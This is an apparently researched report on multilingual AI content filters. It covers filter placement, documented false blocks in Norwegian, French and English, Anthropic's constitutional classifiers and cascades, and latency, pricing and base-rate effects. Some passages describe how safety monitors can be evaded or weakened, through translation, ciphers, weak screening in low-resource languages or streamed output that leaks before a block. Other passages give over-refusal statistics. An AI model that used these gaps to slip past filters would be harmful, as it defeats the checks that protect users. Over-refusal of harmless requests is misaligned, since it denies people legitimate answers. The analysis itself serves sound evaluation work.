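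The researchers then ran Azure's text filter on the prompts and the answers, blocking anything it rated medium or high. This let them compare filtering the prompt, the answer, or both on the same conversations. They measured "usefulness", the share of prompts that lead to a relevant, harmless answer, and "harmful exposure", the share that lead to a harmful answer. Human annotators decided which answers were harmful and which were relevant.

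Filtering only the answers gave the highest usefulness of the three arrangements. Filtering both prompts and answers gave lower harmful exposure but blocked more. The researchers explain that GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 often respond safely to prompts that a filter would have blocked. A filter on the answers lets these replies through, such as a considerate refusal or a safe suggestion in response to an alarming question. The ordering was the same for GPT-5's answers to 5,654 ToxicChat prompts, with a different filter and automatic grading.

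The team also tried having another language model rewrite blocked answers to make them safer, and the filter checked each rewrite before the user saw it. This recovered most of the blocked conversations. Users saw the same number of harmful answers as with blocking, but the sample was too small to show that the two methods are equally safe. A few rewrites on sensitive topics left out information about where to get support.

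The best placement for a filter could differ by language. Filtering only the answers works well when the main model handles harmful prompts safely, and the model may do that less reliably in Hausa than in English. But filtering answers may have an advantage in some low-resource languages. Anyanwu and colleagues' scoring rules allow for models that answer a Yoruba prompt in English, and a filter trained on English would judge such an answer more easily than the prompt. Measuring these effects would require the same comparison in each language.

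The study's definition of a false block could be misleading in other languages. Hu and colleagues count a false block whenever a harmless prompt gets no answer because of the filter, even if the model's answer was harmful and the filter was right to stop it. This suits a measure of customer satisfaction, since the customer asked a fair question and got nothing. But in a language where the model often misunderstands harmless prompts and writes something offensive, many of the blocks counted as filter errors would result from the model's mistakes.

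### The experiment that would isolate the filter

A direct test would run the same model weights with the filter on and off, in every language, on harmful and harmless requests. The requests should include translations that native speakers have checked and requests that native speakers wrote themselves. Each harmful request should have a harmless counterpart on the same subject, as in Lee and colleagues' test.

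The tester would first generate answers with the filter off, then run the filter on those same requests and answers, as Hu and colleagues did. Generating new answers for the run with the filter on would be less precise, because a model's answers vary between attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that answers varied more in low-resource languages, so the tester should also collect several answers to each request.

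Native speakers would then label every answer as harmful, harmless or a failure to understand, without knowing the filter's decision. For each language, this would give the share of harmful requests the model complies with and the share of those exchanges the filter blocks. It would also give the share of harmless requests the model refuses and the share of the remaining ones the filter blocks. Comparing these figures across languages would show whether the filter narrows or widens the model's safety gap, and how often it blocks harmless requests in the process.

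Automatic grading would be cheaper but less consistent across languages. When Zhang and colleagues had three language models grade the same answers, their agreement was 0.80 in Korean and 0.66 in Javanese, where 1 is perfect agreement. An unreliable grader could make a filter seem to work better in some languages than in others when it doesn't.

The test would have to be large because the filter's recall matters most on requests the model complies with, and these are rare. If a model complies with 5% of harmful requests, 1,000 requests yield only 50 harmful answers. If the filter blocks 80% of those, the margin of error on its recall is about 11 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 5,000 requests per language, or about 25,000 if the model complies with only 1%. Collecting more answers to the same request helps less than adding new requests, because answers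 to the same request tend to be similar.

The tester would also need a smaller run on the live service with the filter on, because a test on saved answers would miss filter outages and cases where the provider passes a blocked request to another model.

Providers are best placed to run the experiment on their own models, since outsiders often can't switch a filter off completely. Outside researchers could run it with an openly available model and guard model on their own hardware, though the results would apply only to that pair. Microsoft already has the procedure from Hu and colleagues' study, but would need suitable prompts and native-speaking annotators to extend it to each of the other seven languages in which the company says it tested Azure's filters.

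## Blocks observed in services in use

Until someone runs that experiment, much of the evidence about filters in live services will keep coming from people who ran into blocks while doing something else. Their records are patchy, but they describe commercial services as customers receive them, and a few cover more than one language.

### The Norwegian case

*Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues, 2026) examines how the language of a prompt affects the answer, above all its length. The researchers put 70 questions about ethics, culture, health and social life to five models: DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A native speaker on the team translated the questions into Norwegian. Each model received each question once in each of the four combinations of English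 or Norwegian prompt and English or Norwegian answer.

Of the 1,400 answers the researchers expected, 26 were missing. All 26 were for Norwegian prompts and involved only three questions. The researchers attribute these gaps to content filters.

| Answers received | Three models on Azure | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene question, English prompt | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Gene question, Norwegian prompt | 0 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
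| Two translation tasks, English prompt | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Two translation tasks, Norwegian prompt | 0 of 12 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Other 67 questions, all prompts | 804 of 804 | 268 of 268 | 268 of 268 |

The gene question was "Is it ethical to genetically modify humans?", a standard topic for an ethics class. DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o and Phi-4 were the three models that failed to answer it in Norwegian. They come from different companies, but the researchers reached all of them through Azure. Claude and Gemini, which ran elsewhere, answered the question in Norwegian.

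A single filter run by the host for all three models would explain this pattern more simply than three separately trained models all refusing the same question in Norwegian and answering it in English. A model's refusal would also normally produce text that could be saved, whereas Azure returns an error when it blocks a prompt. Norwegian is also not among the eight languages in which Microsoft says it trained and tested Azure's harm filters. The shared filter is still an inference, because the study didn't test for one.

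The failures depended on the language of the prompt. English prompts that asked for a Norwegian answer went through, but Norwegian prompts that asked for an English answer failed. So if a filter was responsible, it probably kept the prompt from reaching any model.

Each model received each prompt only once, so a filter that sometimes blocks and sometimes passes the same text could have produced the pattern by chance. The three Azure models received the gene question 12 times, and six of those requests failed. If language made no difference and the requests were independent, the chance that the six failures would be exactly the six Norwegian requests is 1 in 924. This calculation wouldn't apply if a temporary fault affected several requests at once while the Norwegian prompts were running.

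The researchers also didn't log stop reasons, so nobody can confirm that Azure's filter acted or see which category of harm it assigned. Stop reasons would also help explain another 110 answers that end without final punctuation. The researchers think most of these hit the limit on answer length, because models use more tokens (the pieces of text they process) to write Norwegian. About 70% of them are in Norwegian, which fits that explanation. But a filter that cut off a streamed answer would leave a similar ending.

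The two translation tasks are harder to explain. The models had to produce Norwegian versions of a short medical report about a leaking heart valve and a plain explanation for the patient. All five models have gaps on these tasks, so one host's filter can't be the cause. Filters could account for the gaps only if Microsoft, Anthropic and Google all blocked a routine cardiology note in Norwegian but allowed it in English.

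A gap in the data collection seems more likely. A request to translate something into Norwegian makes little sense when the request is already in Norwegian, and if someone left the two translation tasks out of the Norwegian question file, the table of missing answers would look the same. These tasks account for 20 of the 26 missing answers. If they weren't blocked, there is also less reason to trust the researchers' conclusion that a filter blocked the other six, although a missing item in the question file can't explain the missing answer to the gene question, since Claude and Gemini answered it.

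Two simple tests could settle whether a filter or the model was responsible. Azure labels its blocks, so sending the Norwegian question again and saving the full response would show whether a filter stopped it and under which category. DeepSeek V3 and Phi-4 also have openly available weights, so a researcher could run them on their own hardware. If the models answer the same question there, the refusals didn't come from them.

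### Earlier studies that counted blocks by language

*Better to Ask in English* (Jin, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) reports filter rates in four languages for models that are now several generations old. The study tested how well GPT-3.5 and other models handled health questions that people had asked online or that annotators had written from health articles. The Spanish, Chinese and Hindi versions were machine translations. In one experiment, the model was asked to judge whether a possible answer to a question was correct. The table shows the share of these question-answer pairs that a filter blocked.

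| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.2% | 0.2–0.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The range for Spanish comes from two settings of the model's randomness. The two models' other rates are identical, as expected if the same filter screened the same prompts for both.

The differences between languages are small and may rest on very few items. The table of rates doesn't include the number of items behind them. In the smallest of the three question sets (1,230 question-answer pairs), 0.2% would be two or three pairs, and in all three sets together (16,020 pairs), it would be about 32.

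The zero rate in Chinese doesn't by itself show that the service is more likely to produce inappropriate content in that language, as Jin and colleagues suggested it might be. These were ordinary health questions, so most of the blocks were presumably mistakes, and a good filter should have a rate of zero. A filter that couldn't process Chinese would also have a rate of zero, as the word list did in romanised Hindi.

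A service can also block questions at similar rates in two languages but block different questions in each. GPT-3.5 usually declined a different set of questions in each language, which the researchers attributed to filtering criteria that vary by language. A service could block 0.2% of health questions in both English and Spanish, with no question on both lists. The gap in block rates would be zero, even though the service would have answered in English every question it blocked in Spanish.

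Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, studied political topics, on which a provider may want its service to stay silent. They asked 14 models, counting two set-ups of Gemini separately, to describe 2,371 political figures, using whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). Refusals, including blocks, made up 3.3% of the 156,486 responses.

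The researchers sorted these responses into three kinds to separate blocks from the models' own refusals. The first kind was error messages. The second was fixed text, which they identified by finding the same wording in answers about different people. They took both as signs of a filter outside the model. The third kind varied in wording, and they attributed it to the model's training.

Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors. The Russian services GigaChat and YandexGPT returned fixed texts, as did Wenxiaoyan, from the Chinese company Baidu, though rarely. All the models also produced refusals of their own. The method isn't exact, because a model can learn a stock apology in training and repeat it word for word. The language model that identified refusals also made mistakes, such as counting it as a refusal when Gemini correctly said that there are two prominent people called Michael Collins.

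How often a service refused depended on the language for many of the models, though not in one direction:

- GigaChat and YandexGPT had very high refusal rates in Russian, and YandexGPT also had a high rate in Spanish.
- Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic.
- Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese.
- Gemini, with its safety filters at the default setting, refused more than most models overall, but at similar rates across languages.

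These patterns combine all three kinds of refusal, so they don't measure filters alone. The Russian services also refused most often about people born in Russia, so the researchers suggested that the companies moderate with a domestic audience in mind. If so, the gap between Russian and English is deliberate, and better training data in Russian wouldn't close it. The Arabic results have no such obvious explanation, at least for Mistral, a French company. Some recorded refusals were statements that the model didn't know the person, and models may know less in Arabic.

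Gemini 1.5 Pro, with its adjustable filters at the default setting, returned far more errors than an experimental Gemini model from November 2024 with those filters off. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the filters, but some of the difference may come from the models themselves.

### Blocks of harmless English text

Two researchers who built puzzle-like tests in 2026 had material blocked that few readers would call dangerous. Their results show how much blocking can depend on the provider, the form of a text and when it is sent, all of which can distort a comparison between languages. Both researchers worked only in English, so neither compared languages.

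In Potash (2026), *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, one copy of a model sees up to 1,024 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and asks a second copy yes-or-no questions to find out which paragraph the second copy is looking at. Two of the six services, both hosted in China, rejected the largest sets of paragraphs. Z.ai, which hosts GLM-5.3, reported potentially unsafe or sensitive content. Moonshot, which hosts Kimi K3, reported a high-risk request. Neither error identified the paragraph responsible.

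Potash found the triggers by splitting the set in half, resending each half, and repeating the process with whichever half failed. Three paragraphs caused the blocks on Moonshot. They described a class of frigates in Taiwan's navy, a Chinese intellectual the government purged in the 1950s, and Simon Cheng, a Hong Kong activist whom Chinese authorities detained in 2019. Z.ai also blocked the paragraph about Cheng. The search on Z.ai stopped there, so it isn't known whether the other two would have triggered its filter.

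The subjects suggest that political rules caused the blocks, though the paragraph about Cheng also mentions a charge of soliciting prostitutes, which he denies. Z.ai accepted the paragraph when Potash removed the sentence containing that charge. But the same sentence described his detention, so the test didn't show whether the charge or the detention had caused the block.

Moonshot's filter was inconsistent. Ten identical requests in a row failed, though two earlier requests with the same prompt had passed. Seven of the eight games with the full set of 1,024 paragraphs also failed. The other ran to the end, and all 11 of its requests passed with every paragraph included. If every request had the same chance of passing, it would be very unlikely to see both ten failures in a row and 11 passes in a row. Something seems to have changed between the runs, such as the server that handled them or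 the filter itself.

If Azure's filter varied over time in the same way, and the researchers sent the Norwegian prompts in one batch, the six failures on the gene question could have had a single temporary cause. Sending the English and Norwegian versions alternately, on several days, would guard against this.

Prompt length also matters. Three paragraphs out of 1,024 is a block rate of 0.3%. But if one such paragraph blocks the whole request, a prompt with 100 random paragraphs would fail about 25% of the time, and one with 1,024 about 95% of the time. A filter that rarely blocks single sentences by mistake can therefore still block many requests that include a long pasted report.

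The other test hides a logic puzzle in old letters, receipts and logbook notes. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tested 25 models on 600 of these puzzles each. Claude Fable 5.1 answered only 14, because the provider's filter blocked 585 attempts and one more failed in transmission. On those 14, it recovered nearly all the hidden facts, with F1 scores between 0.91 and 1.00. Its average score over all 600 was 0.02, the lowest of any model, so the average alone would make one of the more capable models in the test look like the weakest.

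Other Claude models had fewer blocks: 206 for Fable 5, 176 for Opus 5 and 155 for Sonnet 5. Haiku 4.5 answered all 600. Anthropic provides all of these models, so the company's name alone is a poor guide to how strictly a service filters. Blocks also rose from 206 to 585 between two versions of Fable, so a measurement can quickly go out of date.

The form of the puzzle made a large difference to whether Opus 5 answered it. Eisner presented the same hidden puzzles as a story with a question, as a story without one, and in formal notation. Opus 5 answered none of the 120 puzzles in formal notation but accepted many of those in prose. If all 120 are among its 176 recorded blocks, the filter stopped 56 of the other 480 attempts, or 12%. Eisner didn't establish what in the notation set off the filter.

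Translation also changes the form of a text. A translator may turn a blunt English question into a more formal one, or keep a technical term in English. If a change of notation can raise a block rate from 12% to 100%, a tester who finds more blocks in one language should check whether the translated prompts also differ in style.

### A filter that belongs to the host

Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, recorded a case in which the host is easier to identify. They collected 6,675 prompts from public test sets on malicious software and asked five language models to classify each as a request for working code or for information. The models did not have to carry out the requests.

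One of the five was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights. Young and Moody used it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, and the host in this case was OpenInference. For 123 of the prompts, or 1.8%, the service returned an HTTP 403 (forbidden) error instead of a label. The same prompts failed every time, while harmless test messages to the same model went through. Young and Moody concluded that the host was enforcing a content policy before requests reached the model.

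The filter blocked 115 of the 520 prompts (22%) in one test set, harmful_behaviors, but only eight of the 6,155 (0.1%) in the other sets. Since every prompt came from a test of harmful requests, the filter can't have been screening for malicious software in general. It may have covered other harms, which harmful_behaviors includes and the sets about code mostly don't, or it may have recognised the blunt wording of the harmful_behaviors prompts.

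These blocks stopped legitimate work, because the researchers wanted the model to label harmful requests, not carry them out. A filter may block a classification task because of the harmful request it contains, even when the task itself is harmless. The same problem would affect anyone who uses a hosted model to moderate other people's messages.

Young and Moody didn't compare languages, but their case shows that a host can add a filter to another company's model, which supports the reading of the Norwegian case. Such filters also complicate any test of open models through a commercial host, including part of Anyanwu and colleagues' Nigerian study. Two people using the same open model in Yoruba may get different protection, depending on which company runs it.

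### Complaints from users

Developers using hosted models sometimes report false blocks on the provider's forum. Pierre-Yves (2025), in *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, described one from a French chatbot built on GPT-4o. Azure blocked an instruction to begin by asking whether the user preferred the formal "vous" or the informal "tu", classifying it as sexual content of medium severity. He wrote that Azure also blocked other neutral phrases, and that false blocks were much more frequent in French than in English.

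French is one of Microsoft's eight tested languages, so the complaint shows that a tested language can still have obvious errors. But Pierre-Yves gave no counts for either language. He also mentioned blocks for hate speech at low or medium severity. Azure's default policy lets low-severity text pass, so he may have been using a stricter setting.

A Microsoft moderator replied that the models might be more sensitive in French because of differences in language structure and context. The moderator offered general advice, such as changing the severity settings, but cited no measurements, so the reply doesn't confirm that the models are more sensitive in French. Another user in the thread complained that the filter flagged half of a set of publications about wartime Sri Lanka for violence, but that user didn't compare languages.

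Complaints like these don't show how common false blocks are, because customers whose harmless French requests go through have no reason to post, and a developer who has just lost an afternoon to false blocks may overestimate their frequency. A complaint is most useful when it includes the exact text, as this one does, because Microsoft or anyone with an Azure account can run the sentence and its English translation through the filter and compare the scores.

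### From single blocks to rates

One well-documented pair of requests is enough to show that a block depends on language. If a question passes in English and fails in Norwegian every time someone sends it, the filter treats the two versions differently. Similarly, if a prompt fails on one host and passes on another that runs the same model, the hosts differ. The Norwegian case falls short only because nobody repeated the requests or saved the codes.

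Outside the translation tasks, the Azure models failed to answer one of 68 Norwegian questions, or 1.5%. That question failed on three models and in two conditions, but it counts as one block because the same filter would have been judging the same sentence each time. The true block rate for questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04% to 7.9%. In English, none of the 68 questions was blocked, which is compatible with a rate as high as 5.3%. The two languages could therefore have the same rate or rates several percentage points apart. Measuring a rate of 1.5% to within half a percentage point would take about 2,300 questions in each language.

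Even then, the result would apply only to questions like those in the sample. AI tools wrote most of the 70 questions, and the researchers wrote only the health questions themselves. Sensitive subjects may be more or less common in Norwegian users' questions than in this sample.

Published cases are also a biased sample. If a filter wrongly blocks one in 200 harmless Norwegian questions, a study with 70 questions has about a 30% chance of seeing at least one block. The other 70% of such studies would have nothing to report. Counting the papers that mention blocks would therefore make blocks look more common than they are, while researchers who drop missing answers without comment make them look rarer.

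This kind of evidence rarely shows the harmful requests that a filter misses. A user whose request is wrongly blocked sees an error and may complain, but someone whose harmful request gets through receives an ordinary answer and has little reason to tell the provider. Nguyen and colleagues asked only harmless questions, so their 1,400 requests would not have revealed the problem even if Azure's filter had missed every threat written in Norwegian.

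## What filters cost in computing, delay and wrongly blocked requests

A filter has to check every request, though very few are harmful. The provider pays for the computing, users may wait longer, and some harmless requests get blocked. All three effects can differ between languages, but published figures usually combine all languages.

### Counting the cost of computing

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. A language model uses it to generate harmful and harmless examples, and Anthropic trains smaller Claude models on these examples to serve as guard models. One guard model reads the prompt, and another reads the answer as the main model writes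 it.

To estimate the overhead, the researchers counted the tokens each model would process and applied Anthropic's price for a model of that size. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chatbot, the average prompt had 19,323 tokens and the average answer had 607. The prompt filter reads the whole prompt and outputs its verdict as a single token. The answer filter reads the answer and produces a score without generating any tokens. The table shows the calculation with illustrative prices.

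| Model | Tokens read | Tokens written | Price per million (read, written) | Cost of 1,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 19,323 | 607 | $3, $15 | $67.08 |
| Prompt filter | 19,323 | 1 | $0.80, $4 | $15.46 |
| Answer filter | 607 | 0 | $0.80, $4 | $0.49 |

The two filters add $15.95 to a base cost of $67.08, an increase of 23.8%, close to the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues report. Nearly all of the added cost comes from reading the prompt, so the overhead depends heavily on how people use the service. At the same prices, the overhead is only 6.7% for a 200-token question with a 600-token answer.

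The percentage also doesn't show differences between languages. If a conversation takes three times as many tokens in Amharic as in English, the main model and the filters both use three times as much computing, so the overhead is still about 24%.

### What the overhead bought

Sharma and colleagues tested the filters on attacks that a program generated by combining known ways of disguising a request about chemical weapons. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary by Anthropic, the filters cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. Because that count is small, the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

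These low figures are for a different system from the one people spent thousands of hours trying to break. That prototype refused about 44% of the chatbot's traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. The researchers later built an improved version that covered the same subjects and refused about 1.74%, but the human attackers hadn't targeted that version.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users lose answers. The main model refused 3.6% of real chemistry questions, and the filters blocked another 3.4%. The filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a set of school and university exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set written for specialists. Larger filters generally made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same share of attacks, so a provider can sometimes reduce false blocks by spending more on computing. This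 may not work in every language, because in Sabadin and colleagues' tests, larger guard models were barely better than a small one in Arabic or romanised Hindi.

Sharma and colleagues translated some training examples between languages to make them more varied, and some of the test attacks also used translation. But they report only one figure each for attacks, refusals and cost, covering all languages. If 0.1% of the chatbot's traffic were in Amharic, blocking every Amharic conversation would add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall refusal rate.

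The prompt filter's instructions could also lead it to flag harmless conversations in languages it reads badly. They require it to flag any conversation that is completely unintelligible or in which the user tries to teach the model a cipher or a new language. Both rules make sense against people who hide requests in code, but a filter that can't read Amharic might treat an ordinary Amharic conversation as unintelligible, and a linguist teaching Claude some words of an endangered language would seem to break the second rule. The overall refusal rate doesn't show how often either mistake occurs.

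### A cheap screen before a costly check

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's successor. Its filter judges each answer together with the request, because some harmful answers look harmless on their own. The first version to do this needed 50% more computing than the 2025 design, so the researchers looked for a way to run the full check less often.

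In a cascade, a small filter screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger filter for a full check. A false alarm from the screen uses some extra computing but doesn't block anyone, so the provider can make the screen very sensitive. If the screen uses s units of computing per exchange, the full check uses c, and the screen passes on a share p of exchanges, the average computing per exchange is s + pc.

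In one version, the screen used about a third as much computing as the full check and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The average computing per request was therefore 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 of a full check. The screen accounted for 77% of that, so the obvious next step was to reduce the computing it used.

The final version replaced the screening filter with a linear probe, which multiplies the numbers the main model produces internally by learned weights and adds up the results to get a harm score. For a main model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate filter with 4 billion parameters. Because the probe needs so little computing and passed only about 5.5% of traffic on to the full check, the average computing needed fell to 0.055 of a full check, about an eighth of the previous version's.

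The table compares the four systems. A serious breach is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing, relative to 2025 design | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Full check on every exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
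| Small filter as screen | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe as screen | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% overhead if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. Opus 4 is a large and expensive model, so the same filter would be a larger share of the cost of running a cheaper model.

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system scored requests without blocking them. Anthropic describes it as the rate on harmless queries and calls it an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. In the paper, it is the share of all queries that the system flagged, and some of the flagged queries may have been harmful. The rate is about a third lower than that of the rebuilt 2025 design, which refused 0.073% of live requests. Two versions that used more computing refused fewer requests than the final one.

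Using less computing didn't visibly weaken the defence. Attackers found one serious breach of the final system in about 198,000 attempts. If serious breaches had been as frequent as with the 2025 design, they would have found between three and four on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system may be safer than the 2025 design, but the test is too small to be sure.

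These filters screen only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, topics that few ordinary conversations touch on. A filter for hate speech or self-harm has to handle many more borderline messages, so 0.05% is a poor guide to how often a general filter such as Azure's wrongly blocks requests. Cunningham and colleagues also don't report results by language.

### When the screen reads a language badly

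A cascade blocks a harmful exchange only if the screen passes it to the full check and the full check flags it. Suppose the screen passes on 98% of harmful exchanges in English and 60% in Amharic, and the full check catches 95% of what it receives in each language. The cascade then blocks 93% of harmful exchanges in English and 57% in Amharic. Improving the full check alone can't raise the Amharic figure above 60%.

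In Anthropic's final system, a weak probe would also affect the exchanges it passes on to the larger filter, because the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the larger filter's. Suppose higher scores mean harm is more likely, and the larger filter scores a threat at 2 in both English and Amharic. If the probe scores it at 2 in English and −1 in Amharic, the final scores are 2 and 0.35, so a threshold of 1 for both languages would block only the English version.

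Nobody has published a test of whether the probe is weaker outside English. Oppong and colleagues found that the internal signal for harm in small open models hardly carried over from English to Twi, Hausa or Amharic, which is a reason for concern. But Anthropic's main models are much more capable, and the probe's training data followed the 2025 method, which included translation.

The screen could also make the opposite mistake and flag most text in a language as suspicious. If it sent half of all Amharic exchanges to the full check instead of 5.5%, filtering would take about nine times as much computing per exchange on average. Users might wait longer, but the full check could still clear the harmless exchanges.

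Providers could therefore send every exchange in poorly screened languages to the full check with fairly little extra computing. If those languages made up 1% of traffic, full checks would rise from 5.5% to about 6.4% of exchanges, and a computing overhead of 1% would become about 1.2%. The added computing is thus a weak reason to leave those languages to a bad screen. However, the change would help only if the larger filter works well in those languages. The provider would also have to identify the languages first, which is difficult when people mix languages or use an unusual script.

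### Delay, and accuracy by language

Nvidia has published the speed of a guard model, Nemotron 3.5, and its accuracy in individual languages. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia's researchers built the model from Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and trained it in 12 languages. The model can label a text immediately or write out its reasoning first.

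Without reasoning, the model took 17 milliseconds to produce its first token and 33 to complete its verdict on text. When the request also included an image, those times rose to 60 and 76 milliseconds. These times are for one request at a time on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Someone chatting wouldn't notice a 33-millisecond delay, but an agent waiting for 200 such checks would take 6.6 seconds longer.

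The delay is longer when the model also writes out its reasoning. Singh and colleagues plot this delay but don't give a number. The model writes only a few words in the 16 milliseconds between the first token and the end of a verdict, so an explanation of a hundred tokens would probably add several hundred milliseconds.

The extra wait didn't make the model more accurate overall. Its F1 score for applying a customer's rules averaged about 85% with or without reasoning. Reasoning raised the score from 86% to 89% on rules about tax but lowered it from 91% to 86% on general safety rules. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend the quick label for services where speed matters, and reasoning for audits, where someone needs to see why the model flagged a text.

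The table gives F1 for each training language on the PolyGuard test set, without reasoning.

| Language | Requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 84.6% | 77.2% |
| Spanish | 81.2% | 75.3% |
| Chinese | 81.1% | 75.1% |
| Hindi | 80.7% | 74.2% |
| French | 80.5% | 74.7% |
| Italian | 80.4% | 74.9% |
| Arabic | 80.1% | 76.7% |
| Dutch | 80.0% | 75.6% |
| German | 79.9% | 76.2% |
| Korean | 78.9% | 74.7% |
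| Japanese | 78.5% | 72.8% |
| Thai | 78.1% | 74.4% |

English leads on both measures, by up to 6.5 points on requests and 4.4 on answers. The underlying Gemma model had a gap of 8.1 points on requests before Nvidia's training, which narrowed it slightly. But the PolyGuard test set and part of Nemotron's training data are translated from English, so the gaps may be wider on text that native speakers wrote.

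On another test set, LinguaSafe, the model's scores ranged from 68.9% in Korean to 74.1% in Chinese, with English in the middle at 71.3%. The model scored slightly higher in Russian and Vietnamese than in English, though neither was among its 12 training languages. These results are encouraging, but all the languages tested have plenty of digital text. The scores also don't show how many Thai speakers would have a harmless answer blocked.

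A provider can also reduce the energy that filtering uses by having more users share a chip, but each user then waits longer. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, ran a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, about the size of a small guard model, on Nvidia's B300 chip. With one user, each token took 2.15 milliseconds and 994 millijoules. With 16 users, each token took 6.35 milliseconds and 347 millijoules. Manohararajah and Thangarasa are promoting a specialised chip that they say could return a guard model's verdict in six languages within a millisecond, but they haven't built it yet, and the figure is an estimate from circuit simulations.

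If a filter checks an answer only once it is complete, the user can wait much longer than the filter itself takes to run. A model that writes 50 tokens a second needs about 12 seconds for a 607-token answer, and the user would see nothing until the end. If the same answer took twice as many tokens in another language, the wait would double. The answer filter in the 2025 Anthropic system avoids this wait by scoring the text token by token, but users may then see harmful text before the filter blocks the answer. In a test with about 10,000 attacks, this happened in 117 cases (1.17%).

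### Charging by character or by token

A provider that charges separately for filtering can bill by the character, token or block of text. The choice affects the price for each language because the same content can take different numbers of characters and tokens in different languages. Chinese packs a lot of meaning into each character. The software that splits text into tokens has usually learned from mostly English text, so it tends to split less common languages into more tokens.

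Suppose a customer sends the same message a million times in each of three languages. The character and token counts in the table are invented, and so are the prices of $1 per million characters, $4.50 per million tokens, or $0.90 per thousand blocks of up to 1,000 characters. At these prices, the English bill is the same under all three methods.

| Language | Characters per message | Tokens per message | Bill by character | Bill by token | Bill by block |
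|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 200 | $900 | $900 | $900 |
| Chinese | 300 | 240 | $300 | $1,080 | $900 |
| Amharic | 650 | 900 | $650 | $4,050 | $900 |

The customer pays 28% less for the message in Amharic than in English if the provider charges by the character, but four and a half times as much if it charges by the token. Charging by the block makes the price the same in every language here, but only because each version of the message fits in one block. If the message were a third longer, the English version would need two blocks and the others would still need one.

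A guard model needs more computation to process a text with more tokens, so charging by the token passes a real cost on to the customer. Charging by the character or block spreads some of that cost across customers who write in other languages. Developers comparing prices should use samples of their own users' messages, because an estimate based on English text could be several times too low.

### When harmful requests are rare

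Even a low false-block rate can produce many wrong blocks, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives one million requests in each of two languages, and 0.1% of the requests in each language are harmful. Each language then has 1,000 harmful requests and 999,000 harmless ones.

| | Well-served language | Poorly served language |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False-block rate | 0.05% | 5% |
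| Harmful requests blocked | 900 | 600 |
| Harmful requests let through | 100 | 400 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 500 | about 50,000 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 64% | 1.2% |

The filter blocks about one harmless request for every two harmful ones in the well-served language, and about 83 harmless requests for every harmful one in the poorly served language. The false-block rates differ by less than five percentage points, but this difference affects the number of wrong blocks far more than the difference in recall does.

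If someone sends 20 harmless requests a day, a filter with a false-block rate of 0.05% will wrongly block about one every 100 days. At a rate of 5%, it will wrongly block about one a day, and many people would stop using a service that did this so often.

The share of blocks that are correct depends on how common harmful requests are. If 1% of requests were harmful instead of 0.1%, about 11% of the blocks in the poorly served language would be correct. Public test sets often contain a much larger share of harmful texts than real traffic does, so a filter whose blocks are mostly correct in a test can still block mostly harmless requests in use.

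If recall stayed at 60%, the false-block rate would have to be about 0.06% or lower for at least half the blocks in the poorly served language to be correct. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.06%, a tester would need to run about 5,000 harmless messages without any being blocked. The HateCheck tests had about 900 harmless texts per language, and those were deliberately difficult. A set that size is large enough to detect a rate of 5% but too small to confirm one as low as Anthropic reports.

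### Who bears each cost

The provider pays for the computing, then recovers the cost through its prices. If it charges one price per token for the model and filter together, people who write in languages that need more tokens pay more for both. Whoever builds the filter must also pay for labelled examples and retraining to add another language. Customers may also have to accept conditions other than price. For example, a hospital may be able to get Bedrock's wider language coverage only by letting AWS process its text in another region.

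The filter delays every request it checks, and wrong blocks affect both the people who asked the questions and the developers who have to explain the errors. If a company's staff reviewed every block in the table at two minutes each, the work would take about 47 hours for the well-served language and about 1,685 for the poorly served one. The company might also struggle to find reviewers who speak the poorly served language.

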